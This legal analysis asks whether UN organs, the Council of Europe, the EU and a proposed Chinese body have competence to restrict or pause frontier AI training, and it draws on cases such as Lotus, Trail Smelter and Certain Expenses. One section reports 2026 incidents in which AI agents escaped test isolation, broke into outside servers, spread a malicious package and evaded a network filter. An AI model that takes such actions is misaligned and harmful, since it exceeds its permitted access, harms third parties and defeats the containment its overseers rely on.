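The United States had let the resolution pass six months earlier. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that on the same day the country cast the only vote against another text, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, so it was willing to oppose a text alone. This makes it harder to argue that the overreach was plain from the start, but it does not settle the legal question, because members' approval cannot give a body a power it lacks, as the WHO case showed.

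The objection is stronger as a worry about where the process may lead. The United States voted against the general resolution on military AI in late 2025, after supporting a similar one in 2024. Its delegation warned of a path towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A scientific report can lead to common understandings, then to a framework, and eventually to a treaty. But each step would need its own decision, and a treaty would bind the United States only if it joined. Washington may have sensible political reasons to stop the process early, but they do not make the first step unlawful.

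The Panel's supporters responded mainly by arguing that it was needed. Spain's representative, also speaking for Costa Rica, said that AI creates an interdependence "that demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, wanted those countries to have a fair role in shaping AI governance and regretted the call for a vote. Britain asked the Panel's members to agree on working procedures and publish them, because few would use its reports without trusting its independence.

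None of this answers the objection about competence, and need alone did not give the WHO competence in 1996. The supporters had a better answer available, because the resolution they had already adopted gives the Panel no power to regulate.

### The Russian-drafted text of November 2026

The draft that Russia put before the Second Committee in November 2026 concerned the same two bodies. 72news.ru reported that its 13 paragraphs affirm the UN's central role in the global discussion of AI. Russia's deputy UN representative, Dmitry Chumakov, described it as a way for governments to review the bodies' first year. The draft also stresses technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity and "digital sovereignty", meaning a state's control over its own data, networks and technology.

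The Russian mission counted 42 abstentions in the vote of 79 to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, but it gives the same figure for a trade text that the committee approved at the same time, so the number may be a mistake. As far as press reports show, the Assembly's plenary had not taken the final vote by 4 December.

Many of the 57 had supported the Panel in February. Most of their complaints, as EconoTimes reported them, were about procedure:

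- Ireland, for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and would influence another UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions there had begun.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.
- Britain said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus.
- The United States objected to the content, saying the draft favoured certain technologies and approaches over others.

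Chumakov listed other charges made against Russia during the negotiations, among them that it was opening parallel talks, quoted selectively from the Co-Chairs' summary of the first Dialogue and paid too much attention to open-source technology. He said Russia had removed the most contested passages. The charge of selective quotation matters for the limits of the mandate because a Co-Chairs' summary binds nobody and represents only its two drafters, but any sentence the Assembly copies from it into a resolution becomes the Assembly's own recommendation or finding. Mexico voted for the draft but asked everyone to respect the mandates that the Assembly had given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part in the second Dialogue, a cost that Resolution 79/325 leaves to voluntary contributions.

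Even if the plenary adopts the text, neither body gains any power from it. A central role in a discussion concerns where governments should talk, and includes no authority to tell any of them to limit AI training.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is an organization of 46 states, separate from the EU, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and states outside Europe may join. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, but China has not signed.

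Unlike resolution 79/325, the convention is a treaty that legally binds the states that ratify it. It covers activities in the life cycle of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its obligations apply in full to public authorities. Each state chooses whether to apply those obligations to private companies or to address the same risks through other suitable measures. This compromise suited governments unwilling to accept a single set of rules for their firms.

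Three exclusions in Article 3 narrow this scope:

1. **National security.** A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law.
2. **Defence.** Matters of national defence fall outside the convention entirely. The drafters had little choice here, because the Council of Europe's own statute of 1949 excludes defence from the organization's competence.
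3. **Research and development.** The convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing is done in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The third exclusion covers most training runs, since a model in training is not yet available for use. But the exclusion has an exception for some testing. When OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face's servers during a test in July 2026, they could have exposed the personal data of people who had nothing to do with the test, so a lawyer could argue that testing of this kind comes under the convention. That argument would be much harder to make for an ordinary training run on an isolated cluster, because the computation affects nobody outside until someone uses the model.

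Article 16(4) of the convention requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on "certain uses" of AI systems where it considers those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This legal duty is modest because each state decides for itself which uses are incompatible, and no international organ can override its finding that a moratorium is unnecessary. The duty also concerns only how AI is used, so a government could, for example, ban police from scanning faces in a crowd without stopping any training runs.

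A Conference of the Parties, made up of the ratifying states, oversees the convention. It may recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty, receive national reports, consider amendments and help settle disputes. Its role clearly allows it to recommend that all parties examine a particular use under Article 16(4). It cannot impose a moratorium, and to recommend one on training it would first have to overcome the exclusion for research.

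The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It did not have enough ratifications by the end of 2025. A state that has signed but not ratified must do little more than avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, so the United States, which signed in 2024, is not bound by Article 16(4).

### The EU's powers over models on the market

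The European Union's members have given it the power, unusual for an international organization, to make laws that bind companies directly. One of those laws, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include all frontier models. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

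The European Commission may first demand documents and information from a model's developer. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a large-scale risk, it may evaluate the model and require access to it, including the source code. An EU panel of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation by alerting the Commission to a specific model, which the UN's panel cannot do.

Where necessary and appropriate, Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties under the Act, or reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses a request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

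The power applies to models on the EU market wherever they were trained, so an American company that offers a model in Europe is subject to it. But the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. A company that trains a model in Texas and keeps it in its own laboratory has generally not placed anything on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Act exempts military, defence and national security uses, as well as models made solely for scientific research.

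Some of the Act's duties nevertheless begin during training. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing budgets in advance, this duty can arise before training ends. Developers of such models must also assess and reduce risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use.

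The notification gives the Commission early information. Because activity before release is exempt, the duty to reduce development risks seems to mean that a developer who brings a model to market must account for how it managed the risks while training it. On this reading, the Commission could keep an unsafe model out of Europe but could not order the developer to stop making it. Some might read the duty as a power to halt a training run, but the exemption makes that reading hard to support.

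The law is less clear on further training of a model already on the market, because the exemption covers work done before release. If an evaluation raised serious concern about such a model, the Commission might ask the developer to suspend further training as a measure to reduce the risk. Article 93 does not mention training, and no court has ruled on whether it allows such a request. Even if the article is read broadly, the power would cover one model at a time, after an evaluation, and would not amount to a general pause.

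In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that goes further than the Act. Developers can sign it to show how they meet their duties under the Act. Those who sign its safety chapter commit to continue developing a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta did not. The commitment applies to training runs, but the developer itself judges whether the risks are acceptable, and a company that declines to sign can meet the Act's duties in other ways.

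The EU could try to amend the AI Act to cover training, but it too has only the powers its treaties give it, and the Act rests mainly on the power to harmonize national rules for the internal market. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a general ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did too little to improve the working of that market. A rule that stopped European training runs whose products might never go on sale would invite a similar challenge. It would also miss most of the largest runs, which take place in the United States and China.

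### China's proposed organization

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China published an action plan on global AI governance at the same time, with sections on infrastructure, open-source cooperation, safety and help for developing countries. The plan is a statement of policy and gives no body any power. The proposal came without a charter, and no group of founding states had signed one by the end of 2025.

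The organization's competence would depend on its charter, even though its name suggests cooperation and China has publicly promoted it more as a way to share technology than to restrain it. If the founding states gave an assembly or council the power to recommend limits on training, that body could recommend them to the organization's members. If they gave the organization only the task of running joint projects, a call for a pause would be *ultra vires*. In either case, a charter that the United States did not sign would give the organization no authority over American developers.

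## Domestic jurisdiction over AI development

A state that has joined an organization can still object that a particular subject is its own business. In the UN this objection rests on Article 2(7) of the Charter, which makes three points:

- Nothing in the Charter authorizes the UN "to intervene in matters which are essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state".
- Nothing in the Charter obliges members to "submit such matters to settlement" under it.
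- The principle does not "prejudice the application of enforcement measures under Chapter VII". These are measures such as sanctions, which the Security Council can order when it finds a threat to the peace.

Delegates have argued about what "intervene" means since the UN's first years. Some gave it an old technical meaning, "dictatorial interference", which covers little besides orders. Others held that milder acts can also be intervention, but they have disagreed about whether even a debate counts. Mingashang, in *The principle of non-intervention in international law*, a proposal to a UN commission of jurists, reports that no UN organ has ever adopted a general definition. Under the narrow meaning, a General Assembly resolution that claimed to order a six-month training pause would be an intervention, but a resolution requesting a pause probably would not. Under the broader meaning, the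 request might also be an intervention.

The League of Nations Covenant, the UN Charter's predecessor, protected matters that were "solely" within a state's jurisdiction "by international law", and it left the League's Council to decide which matters qualified. The Charter's drafters chose the looser word "essentially", dropped the reference to international law and did not say who decides. Governments that want to keep the UN out can therefore argue that a subject remains essentially domestic even if a treaty covers part of it. According to Mingashang, international law is still the usual test in practice.

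Article 2(7) restricts only the UN. Some other organizations, including UNESCO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, have a similar clause in their own treaties. UNESCO had the best case of the five agencies for calling for a pause, but a member opposed to a pause could still object that the call interfered in domestic matters and that making it was not one of UNESCO's functions.

### How a domestic matter becomes international

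The usual test for domestic jurisdiction comes from the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Advisory Opinion No. 4* (1923), on a dispute between France and Britain. On 8 November 1921, decrees in the French protectorates of Tunis and Morocco (French zone) gave French nationality to many people born there who had at least one foreign parent also born there. Some were British subjects, including Maltese families, and Britain protested. France's prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, refused arbitration because he thought nationality was too closely tied to a state's constitution.

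Britain then took the dispute to the League Council, where France relied on the Covenant's clause about domestic matters. Under that clause, the Council could not even make a recommendation if it found a matter to be solely domestic. The Council asked the judges whether the dispute was solely domestic.

The Permanent Court of International Justice described "solely" domestic matters as those that international law does not, in principle, regulate, even though they may closely concern several states. It considered whether a matter is solely domestic "an essentially relative question" that depends on how international relations develop. In 1923, nationality was still domestic in principle. But a state may have made promises to other states that limit its freedom in a domestic field, and a dispute with those states about the promises is then international.

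The judges also explained that a complaining state's treaty claim only has to justify the "provisional conclusion" that it has legal importance for the dispute. The state does not have to prove that the claim is right, but merely citing a treaty or bringing the dispute to an international body is not enough.

Britain met this standard. It argued that its old treaties with Morocco and Tunis gave British subjects there a status that ruled out forced French nationality. France replied that the treaties had lapsed. Settling that point required international law, so the dispute was not solely domestic. The judges added that this did not make the decrees unlawful. A state may still have the right to adopt a measure when the matter is not exclusively its own to decide.

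Later lawyers mostly followed this approach. The American scholar Lawrence Preuss, whom Mingashang quotes, concluded that no matter is domestic by nature and that any matter may become the subject of a treaty. A minority thought that treaties only make exceptions to a state's autonomy and can never eliminate it. The two views are closer than they look, because a rule removes only the part of a subject it covers from domestic jurisdiction. If states agreed to a treaty on AI models that help design pathogens, training those models would no longer be a purely domestic matter, but training a translation model would remain one.

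### The argument from sovereignty

A government that opposes an international pause can put its case in four premises:

1. A training run takes place on the territory of one state and under its laws.
2. No treaty in force limits training.
3. What no international rule limits is the state's own affair.
4. An outside body may not intervene in a state's own affairs.

If all four are true, no international body may intervene to stop or limit training. Two judgments support the third premise in particular.

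In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, Lieutenant Demons. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if a rule of international law permitted it, while Turkey argued that it could do so unless a rule prohibited it. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice agreed with Turkey, reasoning that "[r]estrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case.

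The *Lotus* presumption puts the burden on those who want a limit. The United States needs no rule permitting its companies to train frontier models, and anyone who thinks it must restrain them has to identify a rule that requires it to do so. States can displace the presumption, as later treaties on the law of the sea did for ship collisions by generally reserving prosecution to the ship's flag state or the officer's own state.

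The second judgment concerned American support for the contras, a rebel force that fought Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had breached its duty not to intervene by arming, training and financing them. The United States had complained, among other things, that Nicaragua was building up an excessive army. The court answered that international law does not limit the level of a state's armaments, except through rules the state has accepted by treaty or otherwise.

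If a state may build as many tanks as it likes, it may presumably train as many AI models as it likes. But the judges were rejecting an excuse for coercion by another state. They were not asked whether a UN organ may discuss armaments or propose limits on them. The words "in some other way" also cover customary law, which can bind a state that has signed nothing. Customary law grows out of the general practice of states when they treat that practice as legally required.

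Donald Trump made the argument in political terms at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said his country rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, Boston 25 News reported. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", but also said his government would watch the technology closely.

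The quoted remarks do not refer to Article 2(7), and their rejection of "any attempt" goes further than that article. It would include a treaty that the United States negotiated and joined freely, which is a use of sovereignty rather than a breach of it. The remarks could still have some legal weight. A customary limit on training would need broad support from states, including those that do the training, and a state that consistently objects while such a rule is forming can usually stay outside it.

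France, like the United States, wants national control over AI. In the same debate, Macron said that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and that France intended to join the race for frontier models. He also called for audits of the models and for cooperation on AI in space, defence and cybersecurity.

### What the 2026 incidents add

The first premise is true of the computation but less clearly true of what AI agents do once they can reach the internet. This was a large part of why AI dominated the Assembly's opening week. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributed the new attention to incidents in which AI had slipped out of human control and to warnings from company insiders.

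The best known incident is the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in it during an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests, and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. On 20 September, according to OpenAI, an agent got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions.

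Only the September agent was in a training run, and it did the least damage. The other agents were being tested, so the July incidents are better evidence for secure testing than for a training pause. Still, the September case shows that training is not always isolated from outside systems. Developers now train agents by letting them act with software tools, and these agents can reach other people's systems before training ends.

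These incidents are weaker evidence of harm across borders. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so an attack by one on the other could be a purely domestic matter. But Hugging Face serves users worldwide, and a package on a public software index can run on a machine in any country. The risk of harm abroad is therefore easy to show, but serious harm to a second state is not yet well documented.

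Even clear harm abroad would not by itself make the subject international. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice expressly accepted that a matter can closely concern other states and still be domestic. Effects abroad do change the position of the state that suffers them. In the *Lotus* case, the same court held that Turkey could take into account that a collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory. By the same reasoning, if an American AI agent broke into a hospital's servers in Kenya, Kenya could apply its criminal law to the people responsible. It could not send its police to the data centre, because the *Lotus* judgment bars a state from exercising power on another's territory without a rule that permits it. Kenya's jurisdiction over the crime would not give the UN any competence over the matter.

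### The duty to prevent harm abroad

Training AI systems is a matter of domestic jurisdiction unless a rule of international law governs it. Treaties contain almost no such rules. The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out most research and development, and the EU's AI Act, which rests on treaties among 27 states, regulates training only in limited respects. Customary law is more relevant because it obliges every state to take care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states.

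In the classic case, Trail Smelter, a smelter at Trail in British Columbia gave off sulphur dioxide that drifted over the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The United States and Canada set up an arbitral tribunal by treaty in 1935. In its final award of 1941, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also limited how much sulphur dioxide the smelter could emit, depending on the weather. An international body thus restricted an industrial process inside one country in great detail.

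The International Court of Justice stated a broader rule in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors had died. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It held that every state has an obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states, wording that is not limited to fumes or to the environment.

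The International Court of Justice returned to the duty in its unanimous advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. It said that states must use all the means at their disposal to prevent activities under their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the climate system. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state that took the measures a careful government would take is not at fault merely because harm occurred. How much care a state owes depends on the size of the risk, the available science, international standards and its own capacity. The duty includes regulating private companies, so a government cannot answer a complaint about emissions by pointing out that a company owns the power station. The same presumably applies to a data centre.

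Whether the duty extends to AI is unsettled. The case for it rests mainly on Corfu Channel. An AI agent that breaks into foreign computers does something that would be illegal in almost any country, and after the summer of 2026 a government with a frontier developer on its territory cannot easily claim that it did not foresee the risk. Guterres also had new science to cite in his farewell address. According to Boston 25 News, a UN report warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm from AI.

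There are serious arguments on the other side:

- **The precedents are physical.** In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles on preventing harm across borders, and it limited them to activities that do harm through their "physical consequences". An intrusion that shuts down a power grid might qualify. Stolen data or a flood of false news probably would not.
- **States disagree about computers.** UN members have endorsed a norm against knowingly letting others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but as a voluntary one. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to make due diligence a general legal duty.
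- **The evidence is thinner.** The climate opinion drew on decades of measurement and on treaties with nearly universal membership. AI has one young scientific panel and no such treaty, and experts still disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are.

The duty probably applies when a state knows that agents on its territory have been breaking into systems abroad and does nothing to make the developer contain them, since it is hard to see how that state has taken reasonable care. The duty is much less likely to cover the general worry that some future model may be dangerous, because a court would want a more definite account of the harm and of how training leads to it.

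For agents that escape from tests, the obvious measures of reasonable care are isolation, monitoring and prompt warning to the victims. A pause would become a legal duty only if milder measures clearly could not reduce the risk. Under the 2001 articles, if one state believes that an activity in another may cause it significant harm and the two consult about it, the second state should, on request and where appropriate, suspend the activity "for a reasonable period". But the articles are not a treaty, and there is little sign that states regard this particular provision as binding custom.

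To refute the second premise, supporters of international oversight need only show a legal ground with provisional weight under the 1923 test. They have one for agents that can reach foreign systems. That ground is much weaker for a training run on an isolated cluster with no history of escapes, so the government's claim of domestic jurisdiction is stronger there.

### Human rights obligations

Human rights treaties offer another way around the second premise. More than 170 states, including the United States, have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the rights to life and privacy, among others. China has signed it but not ratified it. The committee of experts that monitors the Covenant reads the right to life as requiring states to act against reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. UN members also pledge in the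 Charter to cooperate with the organization in promoting human rights. Mingashang counts the protection of human rights and the UN's rejection of apartheid among the developments that have weakened the principle of non-intervention.

A government cannot claim that its treatment of people affected by AI is a purely domestic matter. If a developer trained a model on stolen medical records, or police used one to identify dissidents, other states and UN organs could raise this as a question of treaty law.

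It is harder to argue that these treaties require a pause. None of them limits computation, and they generally let governments choose how to protect people, so a government that requires safety tests before release can argue that it has met its obligations. The treaties also apply most clearly to people inside a state's own territory, whereas much of the worry about frontier models concerns people elsewhere. The committee thinks that the right to life can protect people abroad if a state's activities affect them directly and foreseeably, but the United States has long denied that the Covenant applies outside its territory. Some rights also weigh against a pause. A separate covenant, on economic, social and cultural rights, obliges its parties to respect the freedom needed for scientific research, so they would have to justify a long halt as necessary and proportionate.

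### International concern and the power to act

The third premise holds in a weaker form. A matter that neither treaty nor custom limits is usually the state's own affair, but only until such a rule exists. The fourth premise depends on what "intervene" means. If it means giving orders, the premise leaves plenty of room for bodies that only discuss and advise.

An international body may act on a matter only if its constituent treaty or a later agreement gives it the power to do so. Critics of the sovereignty argument often overlook this requirement. They show that frontier AI threatens people everywhere and conclude that the UN, or some agency, may do something about it. Their evidence establishes only that frontier AI is a matter of international concern, which means that a state can no longer answer every complaint by saying that the subject is its own business.

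A matter can be international and still fall outside a particular international body's competence. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to answer the WHO's question about the use of nuclear weapons. The subject was clearly international, and no argument that it was domestic succeeded, but the WHO's constitution did not give it authority to ask that question. The Trail Smelter tribunal could set emission limits for one factory, but only because Canada and the United States had agreed to this by treaty. If the United States had instead complained to an international conference, the conference would have had no power over the smelter, even though its fumes crossed the border.

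An international body can also have a role in a subject on which states have accepted few limits, such as armaments. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice found no limits on a state's armaments beyond those the state accepts. Yet Article 11 of the UN Charter expressly allows the General Assembly to consider the principles of disarmament and make recommendations about them. A government that wants to keep the UN away from its data centres therefore does not help its case by comparing them to tanks.

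## Discussing a subject and acting on it

The General Assembly can recommend principles on armaments but cannot order a state to scrap a tank, even though both acts concern the same subject. Governments that dislike a proposal tend to claim that the body cannot address the subject at all, while the proposal's sponsors tend to assume that a right to debate the subject includes a right to act on it.

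### What the Assembly may discuss and recommend

Most of the Assembly's powers are in Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter. Article 10, the broadest, allows the Assembly to discuss "any questions or any matters within the scope of the present Charter" and to make recommendations on them to member states, the Security Council or both. The Charter covers peace, economic and social cooperation, health and human rights, so most serious effects of AI fall within its scope. Gilmour remarked in a 1965 doctoral thesis, *The Authority of the United Nations to 'Intervene'*, that it is hard to find any subject that some article of the Charter does not touch.

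Article 11 concerns peace and security. Its second paragraph lets the Assembly discuss a specific question that a state or the Security Council brings to it, and make recommendations to "the state or states concerned". But if "action is necessary" on such a question, the Assembly must refer it to the Security Council, before or after discussing it. A government that opposed a training pause could argue that stopping a training run is plainly action, so the Assembly would have to refer the question to the Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

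Article 14 allows the Assembly to recommend "measures for the peaceful adjustment of any situation, regardless of origin", if it thinks the situation is likely to harm the general welfare or friendly relations among nations. It doesn't require proof of a breach of law, so if AI agents from one country's laboratories kept breaking into servers elsewhere, sponsors of a resolution could rely on it without showing that the host government was at fault.

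Under Article 12, the Assembly may debate a dispute or situation while the Council is exercising its functions in it, but may not make a recommendation on it unless the Council asks for one. Read literally, this would let the Council block Assembly recommendations for years by keeping an item open, but in practice the rule is applied less strictly. In its 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice noted that the two organs increasingly dealt with the same matter in parallel, and accepted this as consistent with Article 12. A general Council debate on AI would therefore not stop the Assembly from recommending a pause. An objection under Article 12 would be more serious if the Council were already negotiating a response to a particular incident.

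### The Court's reading of "action"

In 1956, after Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt, the UN General Assembly set up a force to supervise the ceasefire. In 1960 the Security Council authorized a much larger operation in the Congo. Several states, including the Soviet Union and France, refused to pay for one or both. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which Article 17 of the UN Charter obliges members to bear. *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962) held, by nine votes to five, that they were.

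The objectors had argued that only the Council could decide on action to maintain peace, because the Assembly was limited to discussing, studying and recommending. The Court replied that the Charter gives the Council "primary" but not exclusive responsibility for peace. It held that "action" in Article 11(2) means "coercive or enforcement action", which only the Council can order against a state.

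The Court based this reading on the structure of the paragraph. The first sentence lets the Assembly make recommendations on specific cases that states bring to it. If "action" in the last sentence covered every practical step, the Assembly could recommend only general principles about peace, and the first sentence would lose most of its purpose. The Court concluded that the Assembly must refer to the Security Council only those measures that the Council alone can take under Chapter VII of the Charter, such as sanctions and the use of force.

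Deploying the force in Egypt was not an enforcement action, because it depended on consent. The Secretary-General's plan had stated that the Assembly could not ask the force to operate in a country without that government's agreement. The Court added that the Assembly might have been acting under Article 14, where the word "measures" implies some kind of action.

On this reading, asking states to suspend large training runs is not "action", because a state can decline without consequence. Sending UN observers to a data centre with the host government's consent would not be action either. A blockade on chip deliveries to a state that refused to pause would be enforcement, and the Assembly would have to refer it to the Council.

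The opinion also makes it harder to challenge an Assembly resolution. When the UN takes a step that it can reasonably connect with one of its stated purposes, "the presumption is that such action is not ultra vires". In 1945 the Charter's drafters rejected proposals to give the Court final authority to interpret the Charter, so "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction". A state that thinks a resolution exceeds the Assembly's powers therefore has to overcome this presumption, and it has no regular procedure for bringing the question before a judge.

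The presumption applies only to acts linked to the UN's purposes. These are much broader than the purposes of an agency such as the WHO, but the Court said that neither they nor the UN's powers are unlimited. It treated the choice of organ separately. If the wrong organ uses a power that the UN has, the act is irregular inside the organization, but the UN may still have to honour commitments that result from it. An Assembly resolution on AI could therefore serve a proper UN purpose and still take over a task that belongs to the Council.

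The Soviet Union and France still refused to pay after the opinion. Under Article 19, a member that falls two full years behind on its contributions loses its vote in the Assembly. To avoid a confrontation over this rule, the Assembly held almost all of its 1964–65 session without voting. An organ may judge its own competence, but members that disagree can still withhold money or cooperation. A training pause would be especially vulnerable to such refusals, because it would depend on the few states where developers train frontier models.

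### Whether talking is intervention

If a training run is an essentially domestic matter, Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in it. The meaning of "intervene" then determines whether the Assembly may recommend a pause to the host state, or even debate one.

Hersch Lauterpacht, a Cambridge professor who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, gave the narrow reading its best-known form in 1950. He took intervention to mean dictatorial interference, a peremptory demand backed by force or the threat of force. On this reading, a debate, a study or a recommendation leaves the state free to refuse, so none counts as intervention, even when the subject is wholly domestic.

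The main difficulty is the exception at the end of Article 2(7) for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which are the only dictatorial measures the Charter provides for. If "intervene" covers only dictatorial measures, the exception allows almost everything the article forbids. Lauterpacht's supporters can reply that a ban may usefully confirm a limit that also exists elsewhere, in case an organ tries to exceed its powers. This is possible, but it leaves a very small role for an article that its drafters regarded as a basic principle of the organization.

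Kelsen, in *Limitations on the Functions of the United Nations* (1946), drew the opposite conclusion from the same exception. He reasoned that enforcement is the most extreme form of intervention, and that because the Charter exempts only enforcement, the milder forms remain forbidden. Among the forbidden acts he included Assembly recommendations under Articles 10, 11(2) and 14, and even Security Council investigations of disputes. He added that a state might claim to decide for itself whether a matter is domestic.

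Kelsen described what the text allowed but did not welcome it. He warned that states could call almost any subject essentially domestic, and so use Article 2(7) to "paralyze an important part of the activity of the Organization". Because his list of barred acts does not include debate, a follower of Kelsen could accept an Assembly debate about an isolated training run in one country and still object to a resolution asking that country to stop it.

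South Africa went further in 1952, when its delegate, G. P. Jooste, argued that debate itself can be intervention, according to the United Nations' *381st Plenary Meeting*. He said the Assembly has no power to interfere dictatorially in anything, so "intervene" in Article 2(7) must have its ordinary, wider meaning when applied to the Assembly. On his reading, the Assembly's activities are discussing and recommending, and the article forbids either one when it interferes in domestic affairs. He also said that UN debates about a country's internal problems encourage "malcontents" there.

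Jooste's argument from the wording is stronger than his conclusion. An organ has to discuss a matter to some extent to find out whether it is domestic, so a ban on all discussion would in effect let any state block a subject by objecting. At most, the argument supports a ban on debating the merits once the Assembly has found the matter domestic. Public criticism can put pressure on a government, but a government that has joined an organization with a general power of discussion has accepted some of that pressure.

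Lawyers still disagree about whether recommendations can be unlawful intervention. Mingashang cites a 2024 book by Marco Roscini, who holds that intervention by a UN organ can be unlawful without being coercive.

### The practice on apartheid

The UN tested these readings over several years on South Africa's racial policies. In 1946 India complained to the Assembly about South Africa's treatment of people of Indian origin. Reddy and Meer's *Passive Resistance 1946* reprints India's letter, which described a situation likely to impair friendly relations between the two countries and relied on Articles 10 and 14. South Africa replied that the matter was domestic. Britain, the United States and Sweden wanted the Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether it was. The Assembly did not ask the Court, and in December it adopted a resolution on the complaint by 32 votes to 15, with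 7 abstentions.

In a further resolution, *Treatment of people of Indian origin in the Union of South Africa* (1950), the United Nations General Assembly stated that racial segregation is necessarily based on doctrines of racial discrimination. It was now judging South Africa's general policy as well as its treatment of one group. According to a United Nations committee record, a Greek delegate, Palamas, observed in 1954 that the question of competence had caused acrimonious debate but that the Assembly had still adopted six resolutions.

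In his 1952 speech, Jooste tried to keep a broader item, on apartheid as a whole, off the Assembly's agenda, but the Assembly included it anyway. In committee, South Africa submitted a draft that questioned the Assembly's competence. According to the United Nations record, the Saudi delegation answered that Article 2(7) could not impose any limit when the fate of a whole nation was at stake. That is a moral argument and does not explain what "intervene" means, but the committee rejected the South African draft by a large majority.

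In December the Assembly created a commission to study the racial situation in South Africa. Only South Africa voted against it, and 23 members abstained. A companion resolution, which did not name South Africa, called on all member states to bring their policies into line with their human rights obligations under the Charter. The South African government refused to let the commission into the country, so it worked from outside.

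Resistance to UN action on apartheid weakened after South African police shot dead 69 people at Sharpeville in March 1960. The Security Council called on South Africa to abandon apartheid, and Britain and France abstained rather than veto the resolution. Britain had long supported South Africa's objection that apartheid was within its domestic jurisdiction, but in 1961 it voted for an Assembly resolution against apartheid, saying the case was so exceptional as to be in a class of its own. The following year the Assembly voted 67 to 16, with 23 abstentions, to ask members to break off diplomatic relations with South Africa and boycott its goods.

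This practice makes it very hard to argue that an Assembly debate about one country's policies is unlawful intervention. It also shows that the Assembly may address a recommendation to a named state, at least where the state's conduct conflicts with its Charter obligations. It does not settle whether the Assembly may do so on a purely domestic matter. Many delegations voted against South Africa because they thought human rights were no longer purely domestic, and they could think so without accepting Lauterpacht's reading of "intervene". Britain clearly meant its explanation to avoid setting a general precedent.

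The practice therefore supports a debate on AI more strongly than a resolution against one country's training runs. Unless the training affected human rights, sponsors of such a resolution would need another basis for treating the training as an international matter, such as the duty to prevent serious harm to other states.

### Raising the objection in the Assembly

Opponents can first try to block an item when the Assembly votes on its agenda. The General Committee, a steering group of the Assembly's president, vice-presidents and committee chairs, recommends which items to include, and the full Assembly decides by a simple majority. The Assembly can refuse an item, as it repeatedly did from the 1990s onwards with requests to discuss Taiwan's representation. Including an item means only that the Assembly will consider it, and does not imply that the Assembly may adopt whatever delegations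 later propose under it.

Once a draft exists, a delegation can challenge the Assembly's power to adopt it. If a delegation moves for a decision on the Assembly's competence "to adopt a proposal submitted to it", Rule 79 of the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* requires the Assembly to vote on that motion before it votes on the proposal. Rule 121 sets the same requirement for the Assembly's committees.

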